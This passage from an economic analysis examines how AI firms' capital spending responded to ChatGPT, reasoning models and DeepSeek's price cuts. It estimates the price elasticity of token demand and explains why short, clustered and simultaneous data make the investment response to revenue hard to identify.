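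Total capex is flat in the second year and jumps by 40 percent in the third, although AI spending grows at the same rate throughout. Someone who saw only the totals would think the company had waited a year to respond. The industry-wide jump in 2024 may therefore have happened partly because AI had become a larger share of capex, and not only because companies changed their minds about AI. None of the four published its AI spending separately, so the size of this effect is unknown.

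### How the answer depends on the window

Microsoft's quarterly figures allow a comparison over 3, 12 and 24 months. ChatGPT appeared two-thirds of the way through a quarter, so the comparison has two reasonable starting points. The quarter to September 2022 was the last one entirely before the release. The quarter to December included one month of ChatGPT, probably too little time to change spending much.

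The calculation uses revenue from Intelligent Cloud, the Microsoft division that contains Azure. Microsoft moved some products out of the division in 2024, so for the longer windows the calculation combines the annual growth rates Microsoft reported instead of comparing dollar totals.

| Window | Capex growth from September 2022 quarter | Naive elasticity | Capex growth from December 2022 quarter | Naive elasticity |
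|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 0.5 | 15% | 5.0 |
| 12 months | 70% | 3.0 | 69% | 2.9 |
| 24 months | 203% | 3.1 | 232% | 3.4 |

At three months, moving the starting point by one quarter changes the elasticity tenfold, because spending and revenue change so little that a late delivery or a seasonal fluctuation can dominate the result. The elasticities at 12 and 24 months look steadier, but spending grew about three times as much over two years as over one. Estimates of how much ChatGPT raised investment could therefore be 3, 70 or 232 percent for the same company, depending on the period measured.

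The choice of accounting measure also widens the range of estimates, because Microsoft's use of finance leases grew over the period. The 24-month elasticity from the December quarter is 3.4 using capex and 2.6 using cash payments.

None of these elasticities is an estimate of β, because most of the division's revenue was unrelated to AI. In January 2025, Microsoft reported that revenue from Azure's AI services had grown by 157 percent in a year. Capex grew by 97 percent over the same year, which gives a naive elasticity of 0.7. No equivalent figure is available for the first year, when AI revenue started from a low, unpublished base. If AI revenue tripled that year, the elasticity would be about 0.5, and if it rose tenfold, about 0.2.

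For Meta, even the sign of the naive elasticity depends on the years measured. Capex fell from $32 billion in 2022 to about $28 billion in 2023, while revenue rose from $116.6 billion to $134.9 billion (Meta, 2024), which gives an elasticity of −0.9. By 2024, capex had reached about $39 billion and revenue $164.5 billion, so the elasticity measured from 2022 is 0.6. Nearly all of this revenue came from advertising, which AI may have improved but which also recovered for other reasons.

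### What else changed after 2022

Much of the weakness in 2023 spending came from companies reversing their pandemic-era expansion. Amazon had good reason to build fewer warehouses regardless of what happened in AI. It had doubled its warehouse network in a couple of years and by early 2022 had more capacity than it needed, as CEO Andy Jassy explained in Insider Monkey's *Amazon.com, Inc. (NASDAQ:AMZN) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. Its North American stores business went from an operating profit of $7.3 billion in 2021 to a loss of $2.8 billion in 2022, according to GeekWire's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy explains the company's current mindset in surprise debut*.

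In October 2022, Microsoft reported that its business cloud customers were also trimming the computing they already rented, which slowed Azure's growth. Nadella said customers were catching up after the pandemic, when they had started many projects and put off making them efficient. By January 2024 he thought the heavy trimming had ended. The recovery in non-AI cloud demand therefore overlapped with the AI boom, and would have supported higher capex in 2024 even if AI sales had been disappointing.

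Higher interest rates also encouraged restraint. The US Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5 percent by mid-2023, which made borrowing more expensive and gave investors more reason to prefer current profits to future ones. Meta called 2023 its "Year of Efficiency". The four companies could pay for most of their investment from their own cash, so higher borrowing costs probably mattered less than shareholder pressure to control spending.

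These influences pushed spending down in 2023, so they hide part of any early response to ChatGPT. They can also exaggerate the later response. Meta's capex rose 39 percent in 2024 from its low point in 2023, but it was only 22 percent above its 2022 level.

Shortages of chips and data centres delayed spending further. In October 2023, Microsoft credited much of Azure's faster-than-expected growth to a larger supply of AI chips and better use of them. In January 2024, it said that a late delivery from an outside supplier had shifted some capex from the December quarter to the next one. By October 2024, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was naming data centres and power as the main constraints. Because of such shortages, a company's spending may rise slowly even when it decides quickly to invest more.

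### One slow response or several

The record fits two accounts. In one, ChatGPT convinced executives that AI would be a very large business, so they decided to invest heavily and spent the next two years doing so as fast as construction and chip supply allowed. In the other, ChatGPT had a modest effect, and companies raised their plans repeatedly as better models appeared and customers began to pay.

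Microsoft's behaviour in 2023 supports the single-decision explanation. Within five months of ChatGPT's release, it announced a large increase in spending, and in July it committed to higher spending in each of the next four quarters, when AI revenue was still tiny. Buildings take years to complete, and about half of Microsoft's cloud and AI spending in the year to June 2024 went on infrastructure that it expected to earn money over 15 years or more. Some of the spending in late 2024 must therefore have followed from commitments made much earlier.

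Even the April 2023 increase may not have been a response to ChatGPT alone. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much more capable model, in March. Microsoft had expanded its investment in OpenAI in January, and Nadella said on Microsoft's call that month that the company had been building AI supercomputers for three and a half to four years. He already regarded AI as the next major computing platform, so ChatGPT may have hastened a plan that was under way.

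Executives' descriptions suggest that investment responds repeatedly to demand and revenue. In April 2024, Microsoft said its spending for the coming year would depend on demand and on how widely customers adopted its services. In July, Nadella said that servers and other equipment made up more than 60 percent of the cost of capacity, and that Microsoft would buy them for serving customers only if there was demand. In October, he said that revenue from the use of one generation of models would limit what Microsoft spent on training the next. These remarks describe a positive β, although executives have an interest in assuring shareholders that they can stop spending.

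Meta's guidance gives a rough way to divide its 2024 spending increase between old plans and new information. In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, the midpoint of its range for 2024 was $32.5 billion, or $4.5 billion above the midpoint for 2023. Over the following year, the midpoint rose by another $6.5 billion, about 60 percent of the total increase of $11 billion. Some of this later rise could reflect cautious guidance or spending that had slipped from 2023. If caution explains a rise of 10 percent from the first midpoint, similar to the usual upward revision in 2025 and 2026, about 30 percent of the total increase remains as a response to later events.

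It is therefore hard to explain all of Meta's increase by a single decision in late 2022, or Microsoft's early spending by sales. Most plausibly, Microsoft bet early on capability, and then companies across the industry spent more as models improved and demand exceeded supply. A forecast depends on how many events caused the increase. If one event caused all of Microsoft's 232 percent increase, the next event of that size might triple investment again. If four equally important events caused it, each raised investment by only about 35 percent.

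## Spending plans after reasoning models and the DeepSeek price shock

Between September 2024 and January 2025, two developments gave AI companies reasons to change their spending plans, possibly in opposite directions. OpenAI introduced models that use more computing power to answer a question, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek began selling a similar model for a small fraction of OpenAI's price. Nvidia then lost 17 percent of its market value in one day, but the hyperscalers maintained or increased their planned spending.

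### More computation per answer

A language model writes in tokens, or short pieces of text, and each takes roughly the same amount of computation. An ordinary chatbot starts answering at once, but a reasoning model first writes a long series of intermediate steps, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test for AI systems, describes this as extra time to generate and refine reasoning tokens before answering. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer writes 21 times as much as one that gives an answer of that length directly.

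OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifying exam for the country's mathematics olympiad. Its accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think, which gave labs two reasons to want more chips. The post *o1* (2024) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying on launch day that the company wanted future versions to think for hours, days or even weeks. He said answers would cost more, but asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug.

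OpenAI's next model, o3, was an early sign of how much computation reasoning models could use. It scored 75.7 percent on ARC Prize's test in December 2024, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation.

Revenue can grow more slowly than this computation. Business customers paid OpenAI $60 per million tokens of o1's output, including its reasoning, which was six times the price of its main chatbot model. But OpenAI also sold heavy use of o1 to individuals for a flat $200 a month. In January 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI was losing money on those subscriptions because people used them more than expected. When compute spending grows faster than revenue, the naive elasticity rises, even though nobody has decided to invest more because of sales.

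### From o1 to the February earnings calls

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 |
| Late October 2024 | Meta, Alphabet and Amazon each expect higher capex in 2025 |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, the model on which it built R1 |
| 3 January 2025 | Microsoft plans about $80 billion for AI data centres in the year to June 2025 |
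| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, its reasoning model |
| 21 January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate |
| 24 January 2025 | Meta plans capex of $60–65 billion for 2025 |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall 17 percent |
| 29 January 2025 | Meta repeats its range; Microsoft expects each of the next two quarters to be close to the last one's $22.6 billion |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model |
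| 4 February 2025 | Alphabet plans about $75 billion for 2025 |
| 6 February 2025 | Amazon expects to keep spending at its latest quarterly rate of $26.3 billion, or about $105 billion a year |

Several of these announcements contained less new spending than the headlines implied. Microsoft's $80 billion covered a fiscal year that was already half over (Techzine, *Microsoft commits 80 billion to build AI datacenters*). The company's total capex for the first half was $42.6 billion.

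Stargate is a company that OpenAI set up with the investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX to build data centres for OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The full sum would average $125 billion a year, about half of what the four hyperscalers together spent in 2024. However, the partners were still finalising agreements, and construction in Texas had already begun. The first site was probably an existing Oracle project in Abilene, according to Data Center Dynamics. A later agreement with Oracle for another 4.5 gigawatts brought the project to more than 5 of its intended 10 gigawatts, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI vision takes shape as Oracle and OpenAI expand massive Stargate*.

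The $100 billion was around 18 times OpenAI's annual revenue run rate at the time, which was about $5.5 billion. The investors were paying for what they expected the models to earn later.

Meta's announcement was a larger surprise than Microsoft's. The midpoint of its range was 60 percent above its 2024 spending of $38–40 billion (Fortune, 2025) and 22 percent above the $51.3 billion that analysts had forecast, according to *Zuckerberg sees Meta 2025 Capex at $60bn to $65bn in 2025* (2025). In a post reproduced by TipRanks, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had the capital to keep investing in the years ahead. DeepSeek had released R1 four days earlier, but Nvidia's shares had not yet reacted.

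### DeepSeek's prices and cost claims

DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Many commentators compared this with the billions of dollars American labs were spending each year, but DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research, failed experiments and salaries. If final training took a tenth of DeepSeek's research computing, the share estimated earlier for OpenAI, the research computing behind V3 would have cost about $56 million, still far less than the American labs were spending.

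DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that define the model, so other companies could run it and compete on price.

A 27-fold difference in price does not imply a 27-fold difference in the computation required, because OpenAI may have earned a large margin on o1 and DeepSeek may have accepted a small one to attract users.

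Prices were already falling before R1. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the cheapest models of early 2026 cost $0.10 per million input tokens and matched or surpassed GPT-3, which cost $60 in 2020. That is a roughly threefold fall every year. The paper says price cuts accelerated in May 2024, and links this to an earlier price war that DeepSeek started and to a cheap model from OpenAI. Companies that set their 2025 budgets in the autumn of 2024 would therefore have expected cheaper AI, so only the unexpected part of R1's low price could have changed their plans.

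### Why cheaper AI has no fixed effect on spending

When AI becomes cheaper to run, people use it more. The net effect on compute spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, η, the percentage increase in use caused by a one percent cut in price.

Suppose each dollar of compute yields k times as much output as before, and sellers pass the whole saving on to customers. The price falls to 1/k of its old level, so use rises by a factor of k^η. Each unit of output now needs only 1/k as many dollars of compute. Multiplying the two gives

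change in compute spending = k^η × (1/k) = k^(η − 1)

With k = 10, compute spending halves if η is 0.7, stays the same if η is 1, and doubles if η is 1.3. The case where η is above 1 is called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

Sellers may also keep part of the saving. Let φ be the share they pass on, measured in logarithms, so that the price falls by a factor of k^φ. Then

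change in compute spending = k^(φη − 1)

change in revenue = k^(φ(η − 1))

If k is 10, η is 1.3 and φ is 0.5, revenue rises by 41 percent while compute spending falls by 55 percent, because the lab has become more efficient and kept half the benefit. A researcher who divided the log change in spending by the log change in revenue would get an elasticity of −2.3 and might wrongly conclude that higher sales discourage investment.

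The formula describes compute for serving customers and assumes that only the price changes. η does not determine whether a lab that can train a model for a tenth of the old cost saves the difference or runs ten times as many experiments. Demand can also grow for reasons other than price. If η is 0.7 but new uses double demand at every price, a tenfold efficiency gain leaves compute spending unchanged. Rising spending after a price cut therefore does not prove that η exceeds one.

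### What investors and executives expected

Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January, wiping out about $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to that time. The investors who sold argued that if a lab could build and run a strong reasoning model with so few chips, the American companies had planned too many data centres. In terms of the formula, they expected η to be below one.

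An η only slightly below 1 could explain the fall in Nvidia's shares. If Nvidia's value moved in proportion to expected chip spending, an η of 0.92 would turn a tenfold efficiency gain into a 17 percent fall. Investors could also have worried about Nvidia's profit margins, or about customers switching to other chips, without expecting total AI investment to fall. The shares rose about 9 percent the next day.

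Executives at the companies buying the chips mostly disagreed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft responded to DeepSeek by invoking the Jevons paradox, as Deerfield Green's *The Jevons paradox of AI* recounts. On Amazon's February call, Andy Jassy said that in his company's experience cheaper technology had never led customers to spend less on technology in total, and cited the early price cuts in cloud computing. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected lower costs to make more uses of AI worthwhile. Zuckerberg thought it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for capital spending, but he still regarded heavy investment as an advantage for Meta.

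These executives had reason to defend budgets they had just announced, and three of them sell cloud computing. Their argument has some theoretical support. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model software companies that build products on top of AI models. When tokens become cheaper, these companies not only serve more customers but also redesign their products to use longer reasoning, more memory and more tools, so each task takes more tokens. In the model, total demand for computing power then rises by more than the price falls. This result comes from theory and a simulation, so it shows only how η could exceed one.

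Both sides could also have been right about different periods. Companies need time to find new uses for cheaper AI, so η may be below one in the first few months and above one after several years.

### Estimates of the price elasticity

Most estimates of η use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach many companies' models through one connection. Several hosts may offer the same open-weight model at different prices, so researchers can compare prices while holding the model fixed. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used these price differences and found that a host whose price rose by 1 percent lost about 1.11 percent of its tokens. A simpler calculation gave 1.08 percent.

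The standard error on the first estimate is 0.22, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. Within that range, a tenfold efficiency gain could halve compute spending, raise it 3.5-fold, or have any effect in between.

If a developer moves to a cheaper host, the first host loses that demand, but total use of AI does not change. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller than their estimate, and they interpret their results as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They leave open a larger response over longer periods. Some of the measured response may not reflect users' choices, because OpenRouter's software often picks the host, partly on price. Another analysis of OpenRouter data, whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, found an elasticity of almost exactly one.

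A student paper from New York University, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), shows how much such estimates can depend on the assumed size of the market. Lisk grouped models by company and tier because the prices of individual models hardly ever changed. He estimated an elasticity of 0.78 when he assumed that the whole market was twice as large as the use he could observe, and 1.10 when he assumed it was 1.5 times as large. By the formula, a tenfold efficiency gain would cut compute spending by 40 percent in the first case and raise it by 26 percent in the second.

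Anthropic compared the tasks for which business customers used its Claude models in 2025. Among otherwise similar tasks, customers used Claude 0.29 percent less for those that cost 1 percent more, a result the company called preliminary. Without adjustment for other differences between tasks, use was higher for the more expensive ones. Both results compare tasks at one time, which is weak evidence of how total use would change if all tasks became cheaper.

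Large discounts in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenRouter offered two new OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, at half price from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its own prices, by 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). With both reductions, Luna cost 90 percent less than at launch and Terra 60 percent less for most of the period. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. Ignoring the first three days, when the discounts were smaller, these increases imply elasticities of 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

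However, about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from OpenAI's competitors, so much of the increase came from customers switching from other models. Both models were also less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use would probably have grown anyway. When OpenRouter's discount ended, the price of both models doubled, yet their combined daily use over the next six days was 38 percent higher than during the discount. A simple comparison of the two periods would therefore imply that customers buy more when the price rises.

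OpenAI's sales figures are also inconclusive. Friar said in September that enterprise revenue had grown 32 percent from June to July. Fortune (2026) attributes this growth mainly to a larger market share. The price cuts came on July 30, so they can hardly have caused it.

The next table puts these estimates into the formula.

| Source | What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Compute spending after a tenfold efficiency gain |
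|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Similar tasks with different costs | 0.29 | 0.2 times |
| Lisk | Groups of models, larger assumed market | 0.78 | 0.6 times |
| Lisk | Groups of models, smaller assumed market | 1.10 | 1.3 times |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model | 1.11 | 1.3 times |
| OpenRouter, Luna | Use before and during a discount | 1.1 | 1.4 times |
| OpenRouter, Terra | Use before and during a discount | 1.9 | 7.6 times |

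A forecaster needs the market-wide, long-run elasticity, which none of these estimates measures. Switching between sellers biases most of them upward, while short observation periods probably bias them downward. Customers can also respond to costs by moving to a weaker model. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, suggested in June 2026 that the total cost of using AI was pushing some customers to do this.

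Total spending on AI rose after the DeepSeek shock. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on direct access to AI models grew from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. The price of a given level of ability was falling sharply, but customers kept moving to better models, so the average price they paid per token stayed about the same. Open-weight models did not take over the market, although they cost roughly 90 percent less than closed models of similar measured ability. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December.

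### Guidance after the shock

The best test of an immediate response is to compare each company's spending plans from just before the shock with its next statement. Only Meta had published a 2025 figure that allows a direct comparison.

| Company | Before 27 January | First statement afterwards | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $60–65 billion for 2025 | $60–65 billion | $64–72 billion (April), $66–72 billion (July), $70–72 billion (October) |
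| Alphabet | Growth in 2025, but by a smaller percentage than in 2024 | About $75 billion | $85 billion (July), $91–93 billion (October) |
| Amazon | More in 2025 than the $75 billion planned for 2024 | About $105 billion | About $118 billion (July), $125 billion (October) |
| Microsoft | About $80 billion for AI data centres in the year to June 2025 | Two more quarters at about $22.6 billion of total capex | $30 billion for the quarter to September (July) |

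Data Center Dynamics reported that Meta's planned spending range was the same two days after Nvidia's shares fell as it had been three days before. This rules out a large immediate cut but not a small one, since Meta could have moved its plan 4 percent in either direction from the midpoint without leaving the range.

Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion, 43 percent more than in 2024, when its spending had grown by 63 percent. This slower growth fitted what the company had told analysts in October, three months before R1. The plan looked like a bold response to DeepSeek because analysts had expected about $58 billion. Alphabet's shares fell by about 7 percent the day after the announcement, partly because cloud revenue had missed forecasts.

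Microsoft's statement also matched its earlier plan. Two more quarters at $22.6 billion would have brought capex for the fiscal year to $87.8 billion, enough to include the $80 billion for AI data centres. In February, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled some data centre leases, which led to speculation that it was cutting back. Microsoft's capex for the fiscal year, which ended in June, was $88.2 billion, almost exactly what its January guidance implied.

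One would expect all of this from companies that had set their budgets before the shock. They had ordered chips and started buildings months earlier, and could not have replanned a year's investment in the few days between the fall in Nvidia's share price and their earnings calls. Unchanged guidance is therefore weak evidence that executives thought DeepSeek was unimportant, and even weaker evidence that they believed η was above one.

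The later revisions reflect more considered decisions, and all of them raised planned spending. Between the first statements after the shock and October, the combined 2025 plans of Meta, Alphabet and Amazon rose by about 19 percent, using midpoints. Companies typically revised their guidance by about 10 percent in 2025 and 2026. In January Microsoft had expected its capex to grow more slowly in the year from July 2025 than in the year before, but in October it said growth would be faster.

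DeepSeek's prices were only one possible cause of these revisions. Meta raised its range in April, citing additional data centres for AI and more expensive hardware. Alphabet attributed its July increase to demand from cloud customers. By then, reasoning models had spread to all the large labs, and they could have increased demand for chips while DeepSeek's efficiency reduced it. R1 could have done both, since it was cheap and used long chains of reasoning. If reasoning models raised planned spending by 30 percent and cheaper AI lowered it by 20 percent, planned spending would rise by only 4 percent overall, which makes the effects of overlapping events hard to separate.

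The episode is least informative about β, the response of investment to revenue, because AI revenue can hardly have changed in the ten days between Nvidia's fall and Amazon's earnings call. Investors and executives were deciding whether to revise their expectations of future revenue. Their decisions are more informative about δ, the direct response of investment to capability. They also count against the strong prediction that a sudden fall in the cost of AI would quickly lead the largest buyers to cut their spending.

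The 2026 budgets were the first full-year budgets that companies could draw up after the shock. Alphabet's initial range for 2026 was about twice its 2025 spending. If executives had concluded from DeepSeek that they needed fewer chips, a cut should have appeared in these budgets. But by then models had improved and sales had grown for a year, so DeepSeek could still have made the increase smaller than it would otherwise have been.

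## Why a short history leaves the response poorly identified

Models, prices, revenue and investor confidence all changed around the time of each of these events, so no single event is enough to estimate β reliably. The usual solution is to fit a line through many observations and hope that the other influences average out. But the AI boom is only about four years old, so there are few observations, and several of the obstacles would remain even with decades of data.

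### Four points and a line

Suppose a researcher knows how fast a company's AI revenue and AI investment grew in each of four years. The researcher plots the four points and fits a straight line, whose slope is the estimate of β. The standard error of that slope, roughly its typical distance from the true value, is

standard error = s / (d × √(n − 1))

where n is the number of years, d is the standard deviation of revenue growth and s is the typical scatter of the points around the line. Let d be 0.3 and s be 0.25, both in log units. A scatter of 0.25 means that influences other than revenue typically push investment up by 28 percent or down by 22 percent in a year. That is not excessive for this industry. Meta's capex fell by about an eighth in 2023 and rose by 39 percent in 2024.

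With four years of data, the standard error is 0.25 / (0.3 × 1.73), or 0.48. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate in a large sample, but 4.3 here, because fitting a line to four observations leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. The interval is therefore plus or minus 2.1, so an estimate of 0.6 would be compatible with anything from −1.5, where companies cut investment as revenue grows, to 2.7, where doubling revenue multiplies investment by more than six.

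| Years of data | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.48 | ±2.1 |
| 10 | 0.28 | ±0.64 |
| 20 | 0.19 | ±0.40 |
| 70 | 0.10 | ±0.20 |

Real figures have the same problem. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its revenue run rate on those dates was about $2 billion, $5.5 billion and $20 billion. Each series gives two growth rates, and plotting capacity growth against revenue growth gives two points, joined by a line with a slope of 0.19. But 0.6 is a rounded number. If the true capacity was 0.55 gigawatts, the slope is 0.82, and if it was 0.65, the slope is −0.38. Epoch AI warns that there is too little evidence for stable trendlines.

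### More rows in the spreadsheet

Using quarterly data from several companies only partly solves this problem. Four hyperscalers over four years provide 64 quarterly observations, compared with four annual observations for one company, but the same chip shortage, interest rate or model release affects all four companies, often for several quarters in a row.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a simple formula for the damage. If observations come in equal groups of M, and the contributions of any two observations in a group to the estimate have a correlation of ρ, then the true variance of the slope is larger than the textbook variance by a factor of

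1 + (M − 1)ρ

(This ρ is different from the earlier one, which was the response of revenue to capability.) Grouping the 64 observations by year gives four groups of 16. If the correlation is 0.5, the factor is 8.5, and the 64 observations are worth about 7.5 independent ones. Adding more companies or switching to monthly data would hardly help, because four groups with that correlation can never be worth more than eight independent observations. With a correlation of 0.2, the 64 observations would be worth 16.

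Researchers can adjust their standard errors for this grouping, but the adjustment needs many groups. According to *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021), the standard method does not converge on the right answer when the number of groups is fixed, however many observations each group contains. It mentions 42 groups as sufficient, or perhaps as few as 20 if they are equal in size, so four groups are far too few.

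Quarterly reports also make the data look richer than they are. Companies usually compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so two consecutive growth figures share three of their four quarterly changes. Comparing companies in the same quarter removes the shocks they share, but leaves only a handful of differences between a few unusual companies, each with its own reasons for spending.

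### Two lines that both go up

A researcher could instead compare the levels of revenue and spending rather than their growth rates. The fit would look excellent, but only because both series grow steadily. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* estimates that capex at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle is growing 70 percent a year, after correcting for differences in how the companies define it. On logarithmic axes, the slope of a line relating this series to any other steadily growing series is the naive elasticity.

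Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold since each lab reached $1 billion in annualised revenue. The last row of the table is made up.

| Series compared with hyperscaler capex | Annual growth factor | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | 3.4 | 0.43 |
| Anthropic's revenue | 10 | 0.23 |
| Audience of an imaginary gardening podcast | 1.2 | 2.9 |

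If all the series grow steadily, all three correlations are close to one. Gardeners clearly don't drive data centre construction, and the first two slopes are calculated the same way, so their high correlations don't establish causation either.

Two series can be strongly correlated without sharing an upward trend. The statistician Udny Yule showed in 1926 that even unrelated series can have large correlations, which he called "nonsense correlations". They arise easily between random walks, series in which each value is the sum of all the random steps so far. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) describes the correlations between independent random walks as widely dispersed and often large, so a researcher cannot use them to test whether two such series are related.

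Waiting for longer series does not solve this problem. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) studies distance correlation, a measure that also detects curved relationships. For two independent random walks, the true value at any date is zero, but the measured value approaches a random number between zero and one as the walks get longer. Growth rates largely avoid the problem because they remove the accumulated steps, but they return the researcher to four noisy points.

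### When each quantity drives the other

More data would also fail to remove the bias from simultaneity, the case in which two quantities each cause the other. The two-equation example from earlier, i = βr + u and r = γi + v, makes it possible to calculate how large the bias is. The earlier solution for investment, i = (u + βv) / (1 − βγ), has a counterpart for revenue:

r = (γu + v) / (1 − βγ)

A simple regression of investment on revenue estimates the covariance of i and r divided by the variance of r. Let u and v be independent and have the same variance. That variance then cancels, along with the factor 1 − βγ, which leaves

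slope = (γ + β) / (γ² + 1)

With a true β of 0.3 and a γ of 0.8, the estimated slope is 1.1 / 1.64, or 0.67, more than twice the true value. Extra money that investors put in for reasons of their own buys capacity and raises revenue, and the regression counts that investment as a response to the revenue. Even if β were zero, the slope would be 0.49. A century of data would make the estimate very precise but would not remove this bias. In a forecast, a slope of 0.67 would give a multiplier of 2.2 instead of 1.3.

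The size of the bias depends on which kind of shock is larger. If w is the variance of u divided by the variance of v, the formula becomes

slope = (γw + β) / (γ²w + 1)

| Variance of investment shocks relative to revenue shocks (w) | Slope when the true β is 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.12 |

If investor enthusiasm swings twice as much as demand, the ratio is four, which gives the same value as OpenAI's naive elasticity.

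A better method of fitting the line can't solve this problem, because the model has more unknowns than the data can determine. Apart from averages, the data provide three numbers: the variance of investment, the variance of revenue and their covariance. The model has four unknowns: β, γ and the variances of u and v. Many combinations of these four fit the three numbers exactly.

Separating them requires outside information, such as an event that affected investment only by changing AI revenue. Economists call this an instrument. Good instruments are hard to find here because almost anything that changes AI revenue also changes what investors expect. Having few observations makes the problem worse. MacKinnon and colleagues decline to give advice on using instruments with grouped data because neither theory nor simulations support confident recommendations.

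### Spending on revenue that has not arrived

Companies invest mostly for the revenue they expect, which does not appear in their accounts, but the examples so far have assumed that they react to the revenue they have. Epoch AI describes a case from November 2025, when Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure while its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders assembled much of the debt early in 2026, before revenue jumped, and by May annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. The plan was therefore more than five times annualised revenue when Anthropic announced it and about equal to annualised revenue half a year later.

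To see what this does to β, let b be the percentage change in investment caused by a one percent change in *expected* revenue. Let θ be the percentage by which expected revenue changes when current revenue comes in one percent higher. Then

β = bθ

If b is 0.8 and executives treat a strong quarter as the start of faster growth, θ might be 1.5 and β would be 1.2. If they attribute the same quarter to a one-off contract, θ might be 0.25 and β would be 0.2. The company's willingness to invest is the same in both cases. An estimate from years in which every good quarter signalled a better one to come could therefore be useless once growth becomes predictable, because a predictable quarter doesn't change expectations.

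Looking at which series moved first does not help either. Anthropic's financing came before its revenue, so a test based on timing would suggest that investment caused revenue. To some extent it did, but investors may also have been responding to revenue they expected, just as toy shops order stock before Christmas because they expect sales to rise.

Expectations also differ between companies at the same moment. Amodei said in late 2025 that some competitors were taking too much risk with their spending. The journalist taekim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic had simply underestimated demand and would probably suffer for it. Such differences in forecasts become part of the error term u, which can then easily correlate with revenue.

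Some spending is unrelated to additional revenue. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls part of the cloud companies' capex defensive, because a company that does not invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI labs. A company that fears for its existing sales could invest more because its revenue prospects have worsened. Investment would then rise while revenue was weak, which would lower the regression estimate of β.

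### Delays that grow with the project

Estimating β also requires knowing how long a company takes to respond, which depends on the size of the response. Epoch AI estimated the lead time from planning a new model to deploying it for different scales of investment.

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | close to none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
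| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI also expects investors to expand in steps, because a thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if the returns disappointed. Investors are more likely to expand about tenfold, deploy the resulting products, and check the returns before deciding what to do next. Longer lead times delay each of these checks.

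Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) provides some evidence on the construction part of the delay. Among the sites it covers, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, including projections for unfinished sites. The dates are approximate because Epoch AI infers them from satellite images, permits and company statements, and by default assumes 150 days between a finished roof and a working data centre. The figures also exclude the planning and fundraising before construction.

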